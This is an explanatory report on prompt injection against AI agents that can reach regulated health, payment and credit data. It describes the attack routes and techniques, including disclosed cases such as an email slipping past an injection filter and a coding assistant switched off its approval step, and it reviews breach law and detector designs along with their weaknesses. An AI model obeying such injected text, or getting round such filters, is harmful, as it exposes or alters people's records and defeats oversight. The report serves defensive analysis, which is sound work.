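# Prompt injection in systems that handle regulated data: how it gets in and how well it can be detected

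## What prompt injection is and the four routes it takes

Prompt injection is text placed in a language model's input that makes the model depart from what its developer or user intended. A language model is a program that continues text, and companies now build these models into systems that answer customers, sort email and search databases. Anyone who can add text to the model's input has some chance of steering it. If the system can open medical charts or bank records, an attacker may be able to reach data that the law protects.

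Security researchers coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022. In November of that year, Perez and Ribeiro (2022) showed in *Ignore Previous Prompt* that simple handwritten inputs could misdirect GPT-3, then the language model most widely used in commercial products. They studied goal hijacking, where the model drops its assigned task for the attacker's, and prompt leaking, where it reveals the developer's instructions. In their work, the attacker typed the input directly. Three months later, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, hid instructions in material that a chatbot would later fetch for somebody else. Their attacks worked against Microsoft's Bing Chat and against test applications they had built. This meant that an attacker without an account on a system could still target it by leaving text where the system would retrieve it.

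### How many sources become one stream

A hypothetical clinic has an assistant that answers patients in a chat window, reads the clinic's shared inbox, searches a library of treatment guidelines, and passes billing work to a second agent that prepares insurance claims. An agent is a language model that can call tools, such as a database query or an email function, to carry out a task. The assistant can look up appointments and charts and send email, and the billing agent can see insurance and payment details. Health privacy law and payment-card rules cover most of what they can reach.

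When a patient asks a clinic's assistant when her next appointment is and whether she should fast beforehand, the clinic's software assembles the context window, the single stream of text that the model reads before it answers. The software starts with the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions about what the assistant is for and what it must not do. It then adds a description of each tool, followed by the patient's message. Next, it searches the guideline library for passages on fasting and adds the best matches, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The model outputs a request to query the appointment database, and the software runs the query and adds the result. The software would add the body of an email in the same way.

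Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, a systematization of prompt injection research from October 2026, write the stream as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩. Here s is the system prompt, u the user's message and d everything else: retrieved documents, tool results, web pages, stored memory and the replies of other agents. The model is supposed to follow s and u and to treat d purely as material to work on. An attacker inserts a text x into u or into some part of d, and wants the x that maximises

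Pr[JUDGE(R, O) = True],

where R is the model's response, O is the attacker's objective, and JUDGE is a fixed yes-or-no test of whether R achieves O in breach of the system's rules. The formula contains a probability because models choose their words partly at random. The same email can fail on Monday and work on Tuesday, which is why researchers report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the system did what the injected text aimed at.

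### Why the fix for SQL injection does not carry over

Databases once had what looks like the same problem. A website would ask for a surname and paste whatever the visitor typed into a command written in SQL, the language of database queries. A visitor who typed a fragment of SQL instead could get the database to run it. Programmers solved this with the parameterised query, in which the program sends the command with a blank in it and supplies the surname separately, so the database never interprets the surname as a command.

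In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, with no separate slots for commands and values. He gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs, where a candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve the application. The model receives the scoring instruction and the CV as one text, so the hidden line can work as an instruction. He thinks it "very possible" that nobody will ever fully prevent such attacks. He bases that judgement on how current models work and offers no proof, but practitioners have moved towards the same view. Steve Wilson, who founded the best-known ranking of language-model risks, told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that three years earlier prompt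 injection had felt comparable to SQL injection, which developers could largely avoid with enough care. He now regards it as unavoidable.

Model makers try to teach models the distinction between instructions and data by training them to rank text by its source. Damianakis and Psounis summarise the rankings in several vendors' documents. The developer's prompt has high authority, the user's message has medium authority, and tool results, retrieved documents, web pages, uploaded files and messages from other agents have none. Under this ranking, an email to the clinic should not be able to give the assistant orders. But the model only learns the ranking as a tendency, and no separate component enforces it the way a database engine enforces the blank in a query. Damianakis and Psounis also cite controlled measurements in which widely used models failed to separate instructions from data reliably.

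Developers can enforce security rules outside the model, in ordinary software that limits which tools the model may call and where data may flow. These designs give the strongest guarantees available, but only for actions and data flows, so an assistant that is blocked from sending a patient's chart to a stranger can still write a false summary of it.

David C prefers to compare prompt injection to the confused deputy problem, in which someone with low privileges tricks a program with high privileges into acting for them. In the clinic's case, the assistant may open charts but a stranger who writes to the inbox may not, so the stranger's best hope is to get the assistant to open them. An ordinary confused deputy can be fixed, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises organisations to reduce the likelihood and damage of an attack, and to drop the use if they cannot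 tolerate the remaining risk.

Prompt injection is also easily confused with jailbreaking, which attacks a model's safety training to get content the model learned to refuse, such as help with a weapon. Damianakis and Psounis define injection as an attack in which the attacker's text overrides the instructions of an application or a user. Tricking a model that has no system prompt is therefore only a jailbreak, because there are no such instructions to override. An attack is both when it overrides an application's rules to get forbidden content. The difference matters for regulated data because safety training gives a model no reason to withhold an appointment time, which is harmful only if the wrong person receives it. Only the clinic's own rules determine who may receive it.

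### Four routes

A route, which security writers also call a vector, is the path injected text takes to reach the model. Three questions distinguish the routes.

| Route | Who writes the text? | Where does it enter? | Who triggers it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | The attacker, as a user of the system | The user's message | The attacker |
| Indirect injection | An outsider | An email, web page or form field that the system reads while working for someone else | An innocent user, or a scheduled job |
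| Retrieval poisoning | Anyone able to get text into the library or memory | A passage that a search returns | Whoever asks a matching question |
| Inter-agent injection | An outsider at first; an agent then repeats it | A message or shared data from another agent | The handover of work |

At the clinic, direct injection is a person in the patient chat trying to talk the assistant into showing someone else's chart. Indirect injection is an email sent to the shared inbox by someone who never logs in to anything. Its instructions take effect when a receptionist asks the assistant to summarize the morning's mail.

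Some attacks fall between direct and indirect injection. Greshake and colleagues describe a web page that adds hidden text to whatever a visitor copies from it, which the visitor then pastes into a chatbot. This is direct injection by place of entry, since the text arrives in the user's message. But an outsider wrote the text, and the user who triggered it is an unwitting victim, so by author and trigger it belongs with indirect injection. Vendors lean toward the same view, since their instruction rankings give no authority to text quoted inside a user's message.

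Retrieval poisoning is a form of indirect injection in which a search must first retrieve the planted text. The clinic's software compares each question with the passages in the guideline library and returns the few closest. An attacker must therefore write a passage that matches the questions staff will ask and also sways the model once retrieved. On the open web, as Greshake and colleagues point out, an attacker could use search engine optimisation for the matching. The extra work gives the attacker a longer-lasting injection. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's analysis, an injection stored in a document library or in an agent's memory outlasts the session and affects every later session that reads from the store.

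Inter-agent injection happens when one agent passes another an injection that arrived by a different route. If the assistant copies part of a malicious email into a request to the billing agent, the billing agent receives a message from the clinic's own assistant, and that message may show no sign that a stranger wrote part of it. Greshake and colleagues warned in 2023 that an email assistant that both reads and sends mail could spread an injection from inbox to inbox like a computer worm, and that an application that writes to memory it shares with others could also spread one.

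One attack can therefore use several routes in turn. For example, an outsider's email gets the assistant to save a note in the guideline library. Weeks later a nurse asks an ordinary question, the search returns the note, and the note causes the assistant to send the billing agent a request that no member of staff made. Someone who checks only the billing agent's input will see a routine message from another internal system.

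### The route and the wording

In their classification, PIAtlas, Damianakis and Psounis sort attacks only by how the attacker constructs the text. They set aside delivery, which covers the route, the file type and any trick that hides the text from human eyes. They start with a thought experiment in which the attacker's request stays fixed, such as telling an email assistant to send meeting notes to an outside address, and ask what else in the text the attacker could change to get compliance.

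They find six things:

- the instruction itself, for example as a blunt command or as one more step in the user's task
- the apparent source, by formatting the text like the system's own messages
- legibility, by encoding, translating or rewording it
- the reason to comply, such as a claim of authority or urgency
- the situation, such as a role or a fictional scene
- the form of the response, for example by forbidding a refusal

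These six classes divide into 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques. An attacker can deliver any of them by any route, and Damianakis and Psounis regard memory poisoning and inter-agent injection as new channels for familiar techniques.

Publicly disclosed attacks fit this pattern. Damianakis and Psounis analysed thirteen attacks disclosed between 2024 and 2026, separating the text of each from its delivery. All thirteen manipulated the instruction itself, and none used more than three of the six classes. Plain commands on an ordinary web page hijacked a browser's agent, and plain commands in a source code comment made a coding assistant switch off its approval step. Much of the ingenuity was in the delivery. In EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant retrieved the malicious email without a click from the victim. The email's wording also got it past the filter meant to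 catch injections. The sample is small, and it is skewed because most of the incidents involved systems with tools attached.

Attackers change their wording once they face a defence. Damianakis and Psounis compared 4,663 attack templates from thirteen public benchmarks with 4,000 from LLMail-Inject, a competition in which people attacked a simulated email assistant and could adapt to its defences. Text that imitated a trusted source appeared in 35% of the benchmark templates and 76% of the competition's, and obfuscated text appeared in 5% and 69%. A language model assigned these labels, and a correction based on 300 records that the first author labelled by hand lowers the 69% to about 63%, which narrows the gap only slightly. The competition sample also over-represents entries that got the assistant to send an email. Even so, a defence that does well on a standard benchmark has probably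 been tested on a milder mix of wordings than it would face in the clinic's inbox.

Persuasive injection, where the text argues for a false conclusion without giving a command, fits PIAtlas less neatly because the labelling rules assume that every injection gives an instruction. However, PIAtlas does list the false premise among the reasons to comply. Damianakis and Psounis place some attacks from an earlier classification that use fabricated facts or false conclusions under false premise alone.

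### Where the routes stand in the OWASP ranking

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes the ranking that Wilson founded, the Top 10 for LLM Applications. Prompt injection ranks first in the latest edition, released in early August 2026 (OWASP, 2026), as it has in every edition since 2023. All four routes fall under that entry. OWASP classifies injections by how they enter the system, including through direct input, retrieved content, tool output and persistent memory, and by how they spread, up to injections that copy themselves from agent to agent. Retrieval poisoning also falls under the ninth entry, vector and embedding weaknesses, which the trade publication SC Media describes as covering the search technology beneath RAG and AI memory. OWASP keeps a separate list, first issued in December 2025, for systems whose agents act on their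 own.

Prompt injection ranks first in OWASP's list mainly because of a practitioners' vote, which made up three quarters of the score. The other quarter came from incident records. For this edition, OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reported that prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP's explanation is that "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database".

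That may be right, but a low count has other possible causes. An injection that nobody notices never enters a database, and a report may describe the leaked records without tracing the text that caused the leak. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found more than 12,000 injections, so attempts, at least, are not scarce. For sensitive information disclosure, second on the list and the outcome a clinic has most reason to fear, the vote and the incident record agree closely.

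## Regulated records an AI system can reach, and what counts as a breach

An injected email causes legal harm only if the assistant that reads it can reach data the law protects. At the clinic, the assistant can reach charts, insurance details, card payments, staff files and years of mail. Each falls under its own rules. An important difference for prompt injection is whether the clinic must report a record that the assistant opened but never repeated to anyone.

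### The stores

The electronic health record contains diagnoses, prescriptions, test results and clinicians' notes. In the US, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) covers these as protected health information (PHI), meaning identifiable health information held by a provider, a health plan, a claims clearinghouse or a "business associate". A business associate is a company that handles the information for one of the other three. A firm that hosts the clinic's assistant and processes charts in doing so is normally one. Software often reads charts through FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a standard web interface that returns the record in pieces, such as a medication order or a lab result. The scopes of the software's access token determine which pieces the software may read or write, and whether for one patient or all patients.

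More software will soon read charts this way. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published a revision of the HIPAA Privacy Rule on 19 November 2026. It takes effect on 19 January 2027, according to GAO's *HIPAA Privacy Rule*, and providers have until July 2027 to comply. The revision addresses access through personal health applications, which Mayer Brown's *HHS Finalizes Major HIPAA Privacy Rule Changes* (2026) describes as apps managed and controlled by or primarily for the patient. National Law Review's *Focus on Access to PHI* advises that, because of a separate federal rule against information blocking, a provider needs a documented security risk to refuse to connect a patient's app to its record system. Injected text in a chart could then reach a patient's own AI assistant as well as the clinic's.

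Payment card data is covered by the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), an industry standard that binds merchants mainly through their contracts with banks and card brands. Merchants must make the full card number unreadable wherever they store it, and they may not keep the short security code after the bank has authorised a payment, even in encrypted form. If a patient types both numbers into the clinic's chat window to pay a bill, the numbers enter the context window. Unless the software removes them, they are also saved in the conversation log, and the clinic has violated the standard without any attacker being involved.

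Bank and credit files contain balances, income documents and credit reports. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act requires US financial institutions to protect their customers' information. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces this through its Safeguards Rule for institutions outside the banking system, such as mortgage brokers and many consumer lenders, while banks answer to their own regulators. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) protects applicants more than their records, by forbidding discrimination in lending and entitling people who are refused credit to the reasons.

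Where EU law applies, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person, including a customer's delivery address or an employee's sick note, and gives health details extra protection. No US federal law is as broad. HIPAA, for example, excludes the employment records a clinic keeps as an employer, and state laws cover much of what federal law leaves out.

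The rules that apply to a mail or document archive depend on its contents. An old shared inbox usually holds a mixture, such as referral letters, a photographed insurance card and a payroll spreadsheet sent to the wrong address. An organisation that connects an agent to its mail has probably given it access to every category above, even if nobody intended to.

### Copies that the AI system makes

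Retrieval-augmented generation needs an index, which typically stores the passages themselves alongside the numerical representations used to match them with questions. If the clinic indexes case notes along with its treatment guidelines, it creates a second copy of those notes, and the access limits on the original charts do not automatically apply to that copy. An agent's memory can also hold PHI, such as a saved remark that a patient prefers calls after dialysis. Conversation logs may hold the most PHI, since a full log contains the question, the answer and every tool result in between, including charts the model read but never mentioned.

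HIPAA treats these copies like the originals. Its Security Rule, which governs safeguards for electronic records, applies to all electronic PHI that an organisation "creates, receives, maintains, or transmits", according to *Security and Privacy* in the eCFR, the continuously updated online edition of the federal regulations. Patients also have a right of access to records used "in whole or in part" to make decisions about individuals, which seems to include notes in an agent's memory that it consults when deciding how to handle a patient.

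Copies of records can also spread without any attack. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) recounts a 2024 case in Ontario in which an Otter transcription agent joined a meeting of hospital physicians through a recurring calendar invitation. The agent transcribed their discussion of seven patients, which created a new health record, and emailed a summary to the 65 people on the invitation, some of whom no longer worked at the hospital.

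### What the agent's account can open

An injection puts at risk the records that the agent's account can read or change. If the clinic's assistant uses a single account that can read every chart, injected instructions can reach every chart, whether they come from a patient in the chat window, a stranger's email or a planted guideline. If the account can also write, an attacker can try to alter charts, and if the agent can send mail, the attacker can try to have charts sent outside the clinic. The route affects which records are within reach only where the software switches accounts. If the assistant works with the rights of whoever is logged in, an injection typed by a patient can reach one chart, while one in an email summarised for a receptionist can reach whatever the receptionist may see. Cooperating agents widen the reach, because the assistant can ask the billing agent for records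 that its own account cannot open.

In practice these accounts tend to be broad. Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026), in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, describe agents that check the identity of applicants for a consumer credit product. The institution's identity system was designed for human employees with job descriptions and had no procedure for limiting an account to one agent's task. Agents therefore got production-level service accounts by default, with far more permissions than any one agent needed, and access reviews then found permissions that nobody could justify. Auditors can count unjustified permissions against an institution even if no attack occurs.

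Stray credentials widen the reach further. In a fleet of nine agents at a healthcare technology company, Maiti (2026), in *Caging the Agents*, found twelve access keys in one agent's start-up file, including keys to a code repository and to the company's model service. On another agent's machine, any program could read all of the agent's stored credentials. An attacker who takes control of such an agent may get access to whatever its keys open, which can be much more than its tools were designed to reach. Both papers come from practitioners writing about their own systems, so they show that the problem occurs but are little evidence of how common it is. In a survey cited by Bettelheim and commissioned by Imprivata, a digital security company, 28% of 250 healthcare security and AI officials said their organisations had agents in production.

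HIPAA's minimum necessary standard governs how much PHI an account should see. It requires organisations to make reasonable efforts to limit the PHI they use, disclose or request to the minimum needed for the purpose. The standard's treatment exemption covers only "disclosures to or requests by a health care provider for treatment". For example, a nurse's request to another hospital for a patient's medication history is exempt if the nurse needs it to treat that patient. The standard also exempts disclosures to the patient, uses and disclosures the patient has authorised, those that other laws require, and some made for HIPAA compliance and enforcement.

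For uses inside the organisation, the clinic must identify the people or classes of people who need PHI for their jobs, the categories they need and the conditions of access, according to HHS's *Minimum Necessary Requirement*. A hospital may let doctors and nurses involved in treatment see the entire record. That permission depends on their role in treatment, so it doesn't clearly extend to an agent that prepares claims or sorts mail with the same account. In 2021, HHS proposed an exception for coordinating the care of individual patients. It dropped the exception from the November 2026 rule after public comments convinced it that the change would erode confidence in the privacy of health information, as National Law Review's *OCR Finalizes HIPAA Privacy Rule Changes* reports.

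### Reading a record without repeating it

Suppose an email to a clinic's inbox contains hidden text that gets the clinic's AI assistant to search 600 charts for patients with a certain diagnosis. The assistant reads the charts, but the message meant to send the results out fails, and the receptionist sees a normal summary of the morning's mail. The clinic may still have to notify all 600 patients, even though no regulated data appeared in any of the assistant's answers.

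HIPAA defines a breach as the "acquisition, access, use, or disclosure" of protected health information (PHI) in a way that the Privacy Rule does not permit and that compromises the information's security or privacy (eCFR, *Notification in the Case of Breach of Unsecured Protected Health Information*). The definition does not require PHI to leave the organisation. HIPAA elsewhere defines "use" to include examining information within the organisation that holds it, so a model that goes through charts on a stranger's instruction is using PHI for a purpose the clinic could not lawfully choose.

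The clinic must then presume a breach unless it can demonstrate a low probability that somebody compromised the information. Its risk assessment has to cover at least four factors:

- the nature of the information, including how easily someone could identify the patients
- the unauthorised person who used it or received it
- whether anyone actually acquired or viewed it
- how far the clinic has reduced the risk

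In the 600-chart case, the third factor could help the clinic. If the clinic can prove that the text never left its own systems and that no person saw it, it can reasonably conclude that the probability of compromise is low. But the clinic carries the burden of proof, which will be hard to meet without a dependable record of what the assistant sent out. The definition's exclusion for unintentional, good-faith access by a workforce member or a person acting under the organisation's authority does not seem to apply. On a plain reading, software is neither, and the attacker, whose purpose drove the access, was not acting in good faith.

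Encrypting a database may not remove the duty to notify. That duty applies only to "unsecured" PHI, meaning PHI that unauthorised people could read. Encryption protects the records if someone steals the disk, but the agent's query tool returns them to the model as plain text.

The clinic must notify patients without unreasonable delay and at most 60 calendar days after discovering the breach. If the breach affects 500 people or more, it must notify HHS at the same time. For smaller breaches, it keeps a log and reports to HHS within 60 days of the end of the calendar year. If the breach affects more than 500 residents of one state, the clinic must also notify prominent local media within 60 days of discovery. A business associate has up to 60 days from its own discovery to tell the clinic. If the business associate is legally the clinic's agent, the clinic's deadlines are counted from the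 date the associate discovered the breach.

The notification period starts on the first day the organisation knew of the breach, or would have known "by exercising reasonable diligence". If an organisation installs a detector and leaves an alert unread for three months, there is a good argument that diligence would have uncovered the breach three months earlier.

The outcome is similar for a non-bank lender, but the deadline is shorter. Since May 2024, when the FTC's *Standards for Safeguarding Customer Information* (2023) took effect, a lender must report to the FTC when somebody acquires unencrypted information about 500 or more consumers without authorisation. Greenberg Traurig's *FTC Updates Safeguards Rule with Data Breach Notification Requirement* (2023) explains that the lender must presume acquisition wherever there was unauthorised access, and that it has 30 days from discovery to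 file a web form, which the FTC then publishes. The lender can rebut the presumption with reliable evidence that nobody acquired the data. State breach laws separately govern notice to customers.

The GDPR has the broadest definition of a breach, covering any breach of security that leads to the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss, alteration, unauthorised disclosure of, or access to, personal data. The organisation must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely, and must tell the people affected without undue delay if the risk to them is high. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the limit to 96 hours and requiring reports only for high-risk breaches, so organisations should check which version applies.

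| Rule | Agent reads the record, nothing leaves | Outsider receives the record | Record altered | Main time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA | Breach, unless the organisation shows a low probability of compromise | Same test, harder to pass | Security incident; a breach if there was also unpermitted access, use or disclosure | 60 days from discovery, to patients |
| FTC Safeguards Rule | Reportable from 500 consumers, unless evidence rules out acquisition | Reportable from 500 consumers | Not reportable on that ground alone | 30 days from discovery, to the FTC |
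| GDPR | Breach | Breach | Breach | 72 hours from awareness, to the authority, unless risk is unlikely |

PCI DSS does not fit the table because it sets no deadline of this kind. It requires merchants to have an incident response plan that includes notifying the card brands and the merchant's bank, but the time limits come from the brands' rules and the merchant's contract.

The HIPAA notification duty covers unauthorised access and use as well as disclosure, and its 60-day period runs from discovery. Some summaries are too narrow, such as Maiti's, which describes the duty as notification within 60 days of an unauthorised disclosure. A security team working from that description would check only what its assistant sent out and miss the 600 charts.

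### Changing a record

Hidden text could make the assistant delete a penicillin allergy from a chart. This may be the most dangerous thing an injection can do in a clinic, but HIPAA's breach definition does not mention alteration. The Security Rule covers it by requiring organisations to protect the integrity of electronic PHI, meaning that nobody has altered or destroyed it without authorisation. Unauthorised modification, even if only attempted, is a "security incident". The clinic must respond to a known incident, limit the harm as far as practicable and document what happened.

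Whether the clinic must notify patients is a separate question, which requires it to ask whether the deletion also involved an unpermitted access or use of the chart. It usually will have, because an agent generally has to open a chart to change it, and a breach is then presumed. The case is harder if an attacker got the assistant to write to a chart without reading it. The Security Rule defines "access" to include the ability to modify data, but the regulation expressly limits that definition to the Security Rule, so it doesn't apply to breaches. Under the GDPR, the clinic wouldn't need to show access or use, because the definition of a breach includes alteration.

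HHS proposed strengthening the Security Rule in January 2025. The proposal drew nearly 5,000 comments, and more than 100 health systems and other provider organisations asked HHS to withdraw it, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) reports that HHS has moved the final version from May 2026 to July 2027 and reclassified it from "final rule stage" to "long term actions". The November 2026 changes concern the Privacy Rule, so the existing Security Rule still governs an agent that writes to charts.

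### When a changed decision breaks the law

A lender can also violate credit law without leaking or damaging any records. For example, a lender might use an agent that reads applications, consults a library of lending policies, recommends approval or refusal, and drafts the letter. Regulation B, which implements ECOA, requires a refusal notice to give the specific principal reasons, and these must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored by a creditor".

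An attacker plants a passage in the policy library that marks employees of a certain company as high risk. The agent then refuses an applicant who works there. The letter cites insufficient income, a common reason for refusals, although the employer was the deciding factor. The lender never adopted the employer policy and does not know it is there, but the applicant has still received a false reason. Guda and colleagues argue that such an injection can put the lender in violation of the notice requirement even if no further harm follows.

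Their argument is strongest when the injected text adds a factor that the letter leaves out. If the text instead makes the agent misread the applicant's income, and the letter cites income, the lender can reply that income was the factor it considered, although the figure was wrong. If the injection turns a refusal into an approval, the lender has a bad loan and perhaps a fraud case, but it has not committed this violation because there is no refusal letter to be inaccurate.

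Regulation B also excuses a mechanical, electronic or clerical error in these notices if the lender shows that the error was unintentional and happened despite procedures reasonably adapted to avoid it. It is unclear whether a successful injection counts as an electronic error, and a lender that let an agent read strangers' documents with no safeguards would have trouble showing that it had such procedures.

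In May 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew its 2023 circular on how the requirement applies to AI models. The withdrawal did not change the regulation, which remains in force. Guda and colleagues add that the 2026 amendments to Regulation B did not change the accuracy provision either.

Their system shows how a bad policy document can steer decisions unnoticed. A superseded policy remained in the library their agents searched, so the agents kept demanding extra verification from customers who no longer needed it. No attack was involved, and an internal audit found the problem, which adversarial testing had missed. Their agents also had some protection against injected documents, because an earlier stage extracted only the required fields and withheld the raw files from the model. A crafted value in one of those fields could still reach the model.

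When a lender discovers an inadvertent error in a refusal notice, Regulation B requires it to correct the error as soon as possible. If a planted policy caused the error, the lender has to find every applicant whose refusal the policy influenced, including those whose letters look ordinary.

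## Detectors that read the text, and what their scores mean

If a lender catches a planted policy before its agent reads it, the lender won't have to trace applicants the agent wrongly refused because of it. Several kinds of detector try to catch attacks this early by checking each email, document or search result on its way into the model. Keyword rules, trained classifiers, judge models and known-answer tests check the text itself, while probes check the numbers a model computes as it processes the text. Their published scores are easy to misread, mainly because real inboxes contain far more harmless text than attacks.

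### Two rates and a threshold

The true positive rate is the share of attacks a detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags. Suppose 100 injected emails and 1,000 ordinary ones reach the clinic's inbox. If the detector flags 80 of the injected emails and 30 of the ordinary ones, its true positive rate is 80% and its false positive rate is 3%. Some papers report the false negative rate, the share of attacks missed, which is 20% here.

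Most detectors output a score, and the operator picks the threshold above which an item is flagged. A lower threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms, so a true positive rate means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold. Researchers often avoid choosing a threshold by reporting AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless item. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. But AUROC covers every threshold, including those that would flag half the clinic's mail, so a detector can have a high AUROC and still catch too few attacks to be useful at any false positive rate the clinic could accept.

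### Keyword rules and trained classifiers

A keyword filter compares the text with a list of suspicious patterns. For example, in the rule set that Akinrele and Gowda (2026) built for *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, wording that tries to cancel earlier instructions adds 3.6 points, an imitation of a system or developer message adds 3.1, and a word from a dangerous subject such as malware adds 0.9. Certain combinations add extra points, and signs of a harmless context, such as a homework question, can subtract points. The filter outputs the total and a list of the rules that fired, so a reviewer can see the reason for every alert.

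Rules need no model and take very little compute, but they miss any attack whose wording their author did not anticipate. *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (2025) compared early detection tools and found that rules written in YARA, a pattern language that malware analysts use, caught about 25% of attacks.

Two widely used trained classifiers are Meta's PromptGuard 2 and a ProtectAI model that LLM Guard, an open-source security toolkit, uses to scan for injections. The ProtectAI model builds on DeBERTa, a small language model suited to classifying text. DeBERTa splits the text into tokens and computes a numerical summary that reflects how the words relate to each other, and a final layer turns the summary into a probability that the text is an injection. Developers train the model on labelled examples until it gives attacks high probabilities and harmless texts low ones.

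Such a classifier receives only the text, not what the user asked for or who sent the document, so a request to forward a chart gets the same score whether it comes from the patient's surgeon or from a stranger. The operator can submit a document whole or sentence by sentence. In *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*, LLM Guard caught more attacks sentence by sentence, but the additional false alarms outweighed the gain.

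Classifiers take little compute, but their accuracy varies widely. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) describes a small classifier for unsafe prompts that also works from a numerical summary of the text, and its fastest versions took about 40 milliseconds per request. In *DataSentinel*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025) tested the first PromptGuard, which Meta released in 2024, on optimised attacks and on clean data from seven language tasks. It caught every attack but also flagged between 60% and 100% of the clean samples, depending on the task. These figures do not carry over to PromptGuard 2, a later model.

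### A second language model as judge

A judge model can take the user's task into account. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2026) developed AgentWatcher, which runs in two stages when an agent is about to act.

1. An attribution model reads the user's task, everything the agent has retrieved and the action it proposes. It measures attention, the weight the model gives to each earlier token when it processes the action. The software finds the three short stretches of retrieved text with the most attention and keeps about 200 tokens around each.
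2. A monitor model receives those excerpts, the task, the proposed action and a list of written rules. It outputs a short explanation and a yes or no, and on a yes it quotes the suspected instruction.

The rules define what counts as an injection, and the operator can change them. One default rule exempts harmless instructions that the agent needs to complete the task. Wang and colleagues also suggest a rule that instructions in Alice's email do not count if the user asked the agent to read it. A clinic could write a similar rule for emails from its laboratory, but that rule would also exempt instructions from anyone who had taken over the laboratory's email account.

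Wang and colleagues tested AgentWatcher on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do simulated banking, office, messaging and travel tasks while some of the data they read contains injections. AgentWatcher reduced the attack success rate from 22% to 1% or less. When there was no attack, the share of tasks completed fell from 73% to 71%. On AgentDyn, a newer benchmark where outside content more often contains helpful instructions, it stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 48% of its tasks. Wang and colleagues say harmless instructions there can be inherently hard to tell from malicious ones. A check takes 8.2 seconds on a high-end graphics processor, so they recommend running it only before risky actions.

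*PromptSleuth* (Wang, Zhang and Gu, 2025) uses a language model to summarise the system prompt and the incoming text as tasks of two to five words each, such as "manage calendar". The model labels each incoming task as related or unrelated to the permitted ones, and a single unrelated task is enough to flag the text. Rewording an attack does little to help it evade detection, because the summary doesn't preserve the original wording.

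PromptSleuth's false alarm rate and speed depend heavily on the model it uses. On the developers' own benchmark, it wrongly flagged 14% of harmless prompts with GPT-4.1-mini and under 0.1% with GPT-5-mini, and it missed under 0.1% of attacks with either. On AgentDojo, the GPT-5-mini version wrongly flagged 2.4% of harmless prompts and missed 3.4% of attacks. Each check took 13.6 seconds with GPT-5-mini and 1.8 seconds with GPT-4.1-mini.

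For regulated data, the short summaries are a serious limitation. If hidden text tells the clinic's assistant to email a chart to an outside address, the two-to-five-word summary may be just "send email", which is a normal task for an email assistant. Whether the disclosure is lawful depends on the recipient, which the summary may leave out. A check on the outgoing message could examine the address.

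A judge is also a language model that reads the attacker's text, so an attacker can try to inject the judge. PromptSleuth puts its own instructions in the system prompt and the suspect text in the user's message, but the model's separation of the two is only a learned tendency, which is the weakness that injections exploit.

### Known-answer tests

A known-answer test uses that weakness as the detector. The software picks a random secret string and asks a separate model to repeat it while ignoring the text that follows, and then adds the suspect text. If the string is missing from the reply, the model has probably followed an instruction hidden in the text. Liu and colleagues write the rule as

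flag x if k ∉ g(s, x),

where x is the suspect text, k the secret string, s the instruction to repeat it, and g the reply of the detection model. The test can use any text, and the attacker cannot know k in advance.

Ordinary models make mediocre detectors of this kind, because they sometimes resist an injection that would work on the clinic's assistant. DataSentinel, by Liu and colleagues, trains the detection model to follow injected instructions more readily. In each round, an optimiser searches for attack text that passes the test and still hijacks the protected model. Training then teaches the detection model to leave out the secret string when it reads those attacks and to repeat it when it reads clean text. Three rounds took about three hours on one graphics processor. A check takes about 1.6 seconds, or 0.7 with a smaller model.

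Liu and colleagues report that, in their main comparison, DataSentinel flagged one of 700 clean samples and missed at most 7% of existing attacks. But 700 samples are too few to establish a very low false positive rate. A detector that wrongly flags 0.5% of clean text would flag at most one sample in about one in seven such tests.

The results are also weaker on other people's data. Wang, Zhang and Gu found that DataSentinel missed 49% of attacks on AgentDojo and 67% on their own benchmark, which they designed to be harder and used to promote a rival method. In AgentWatcher's tests on long documents with no attack present, the quality score for summaries of government reports fell from 0.31 to 0.07 when DataSentinel screened the input. DataSentinel was probably blocking most of the harmless reports, which suggests it could also block harmless charts that run to hundreds of pages.

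The test also depends on the injected text giving the detection model a different task. Liu and colleagues found that DataSentinel missed 87% of attacks tuned to evade it when the injected task and the real one were both to judge the sentiment of a text. In that case, the attacker only needs to influence the answer. A false claim planted in a clinical note also gives the detection model no instruction to follow.

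### Probes of the model's activations

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer it represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations or hidden states, which reflect the token's context. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. *PIShield* (2025) uses such a probe to detect injections. The assistant has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe needs no extra call to a language model and adds very little computation.

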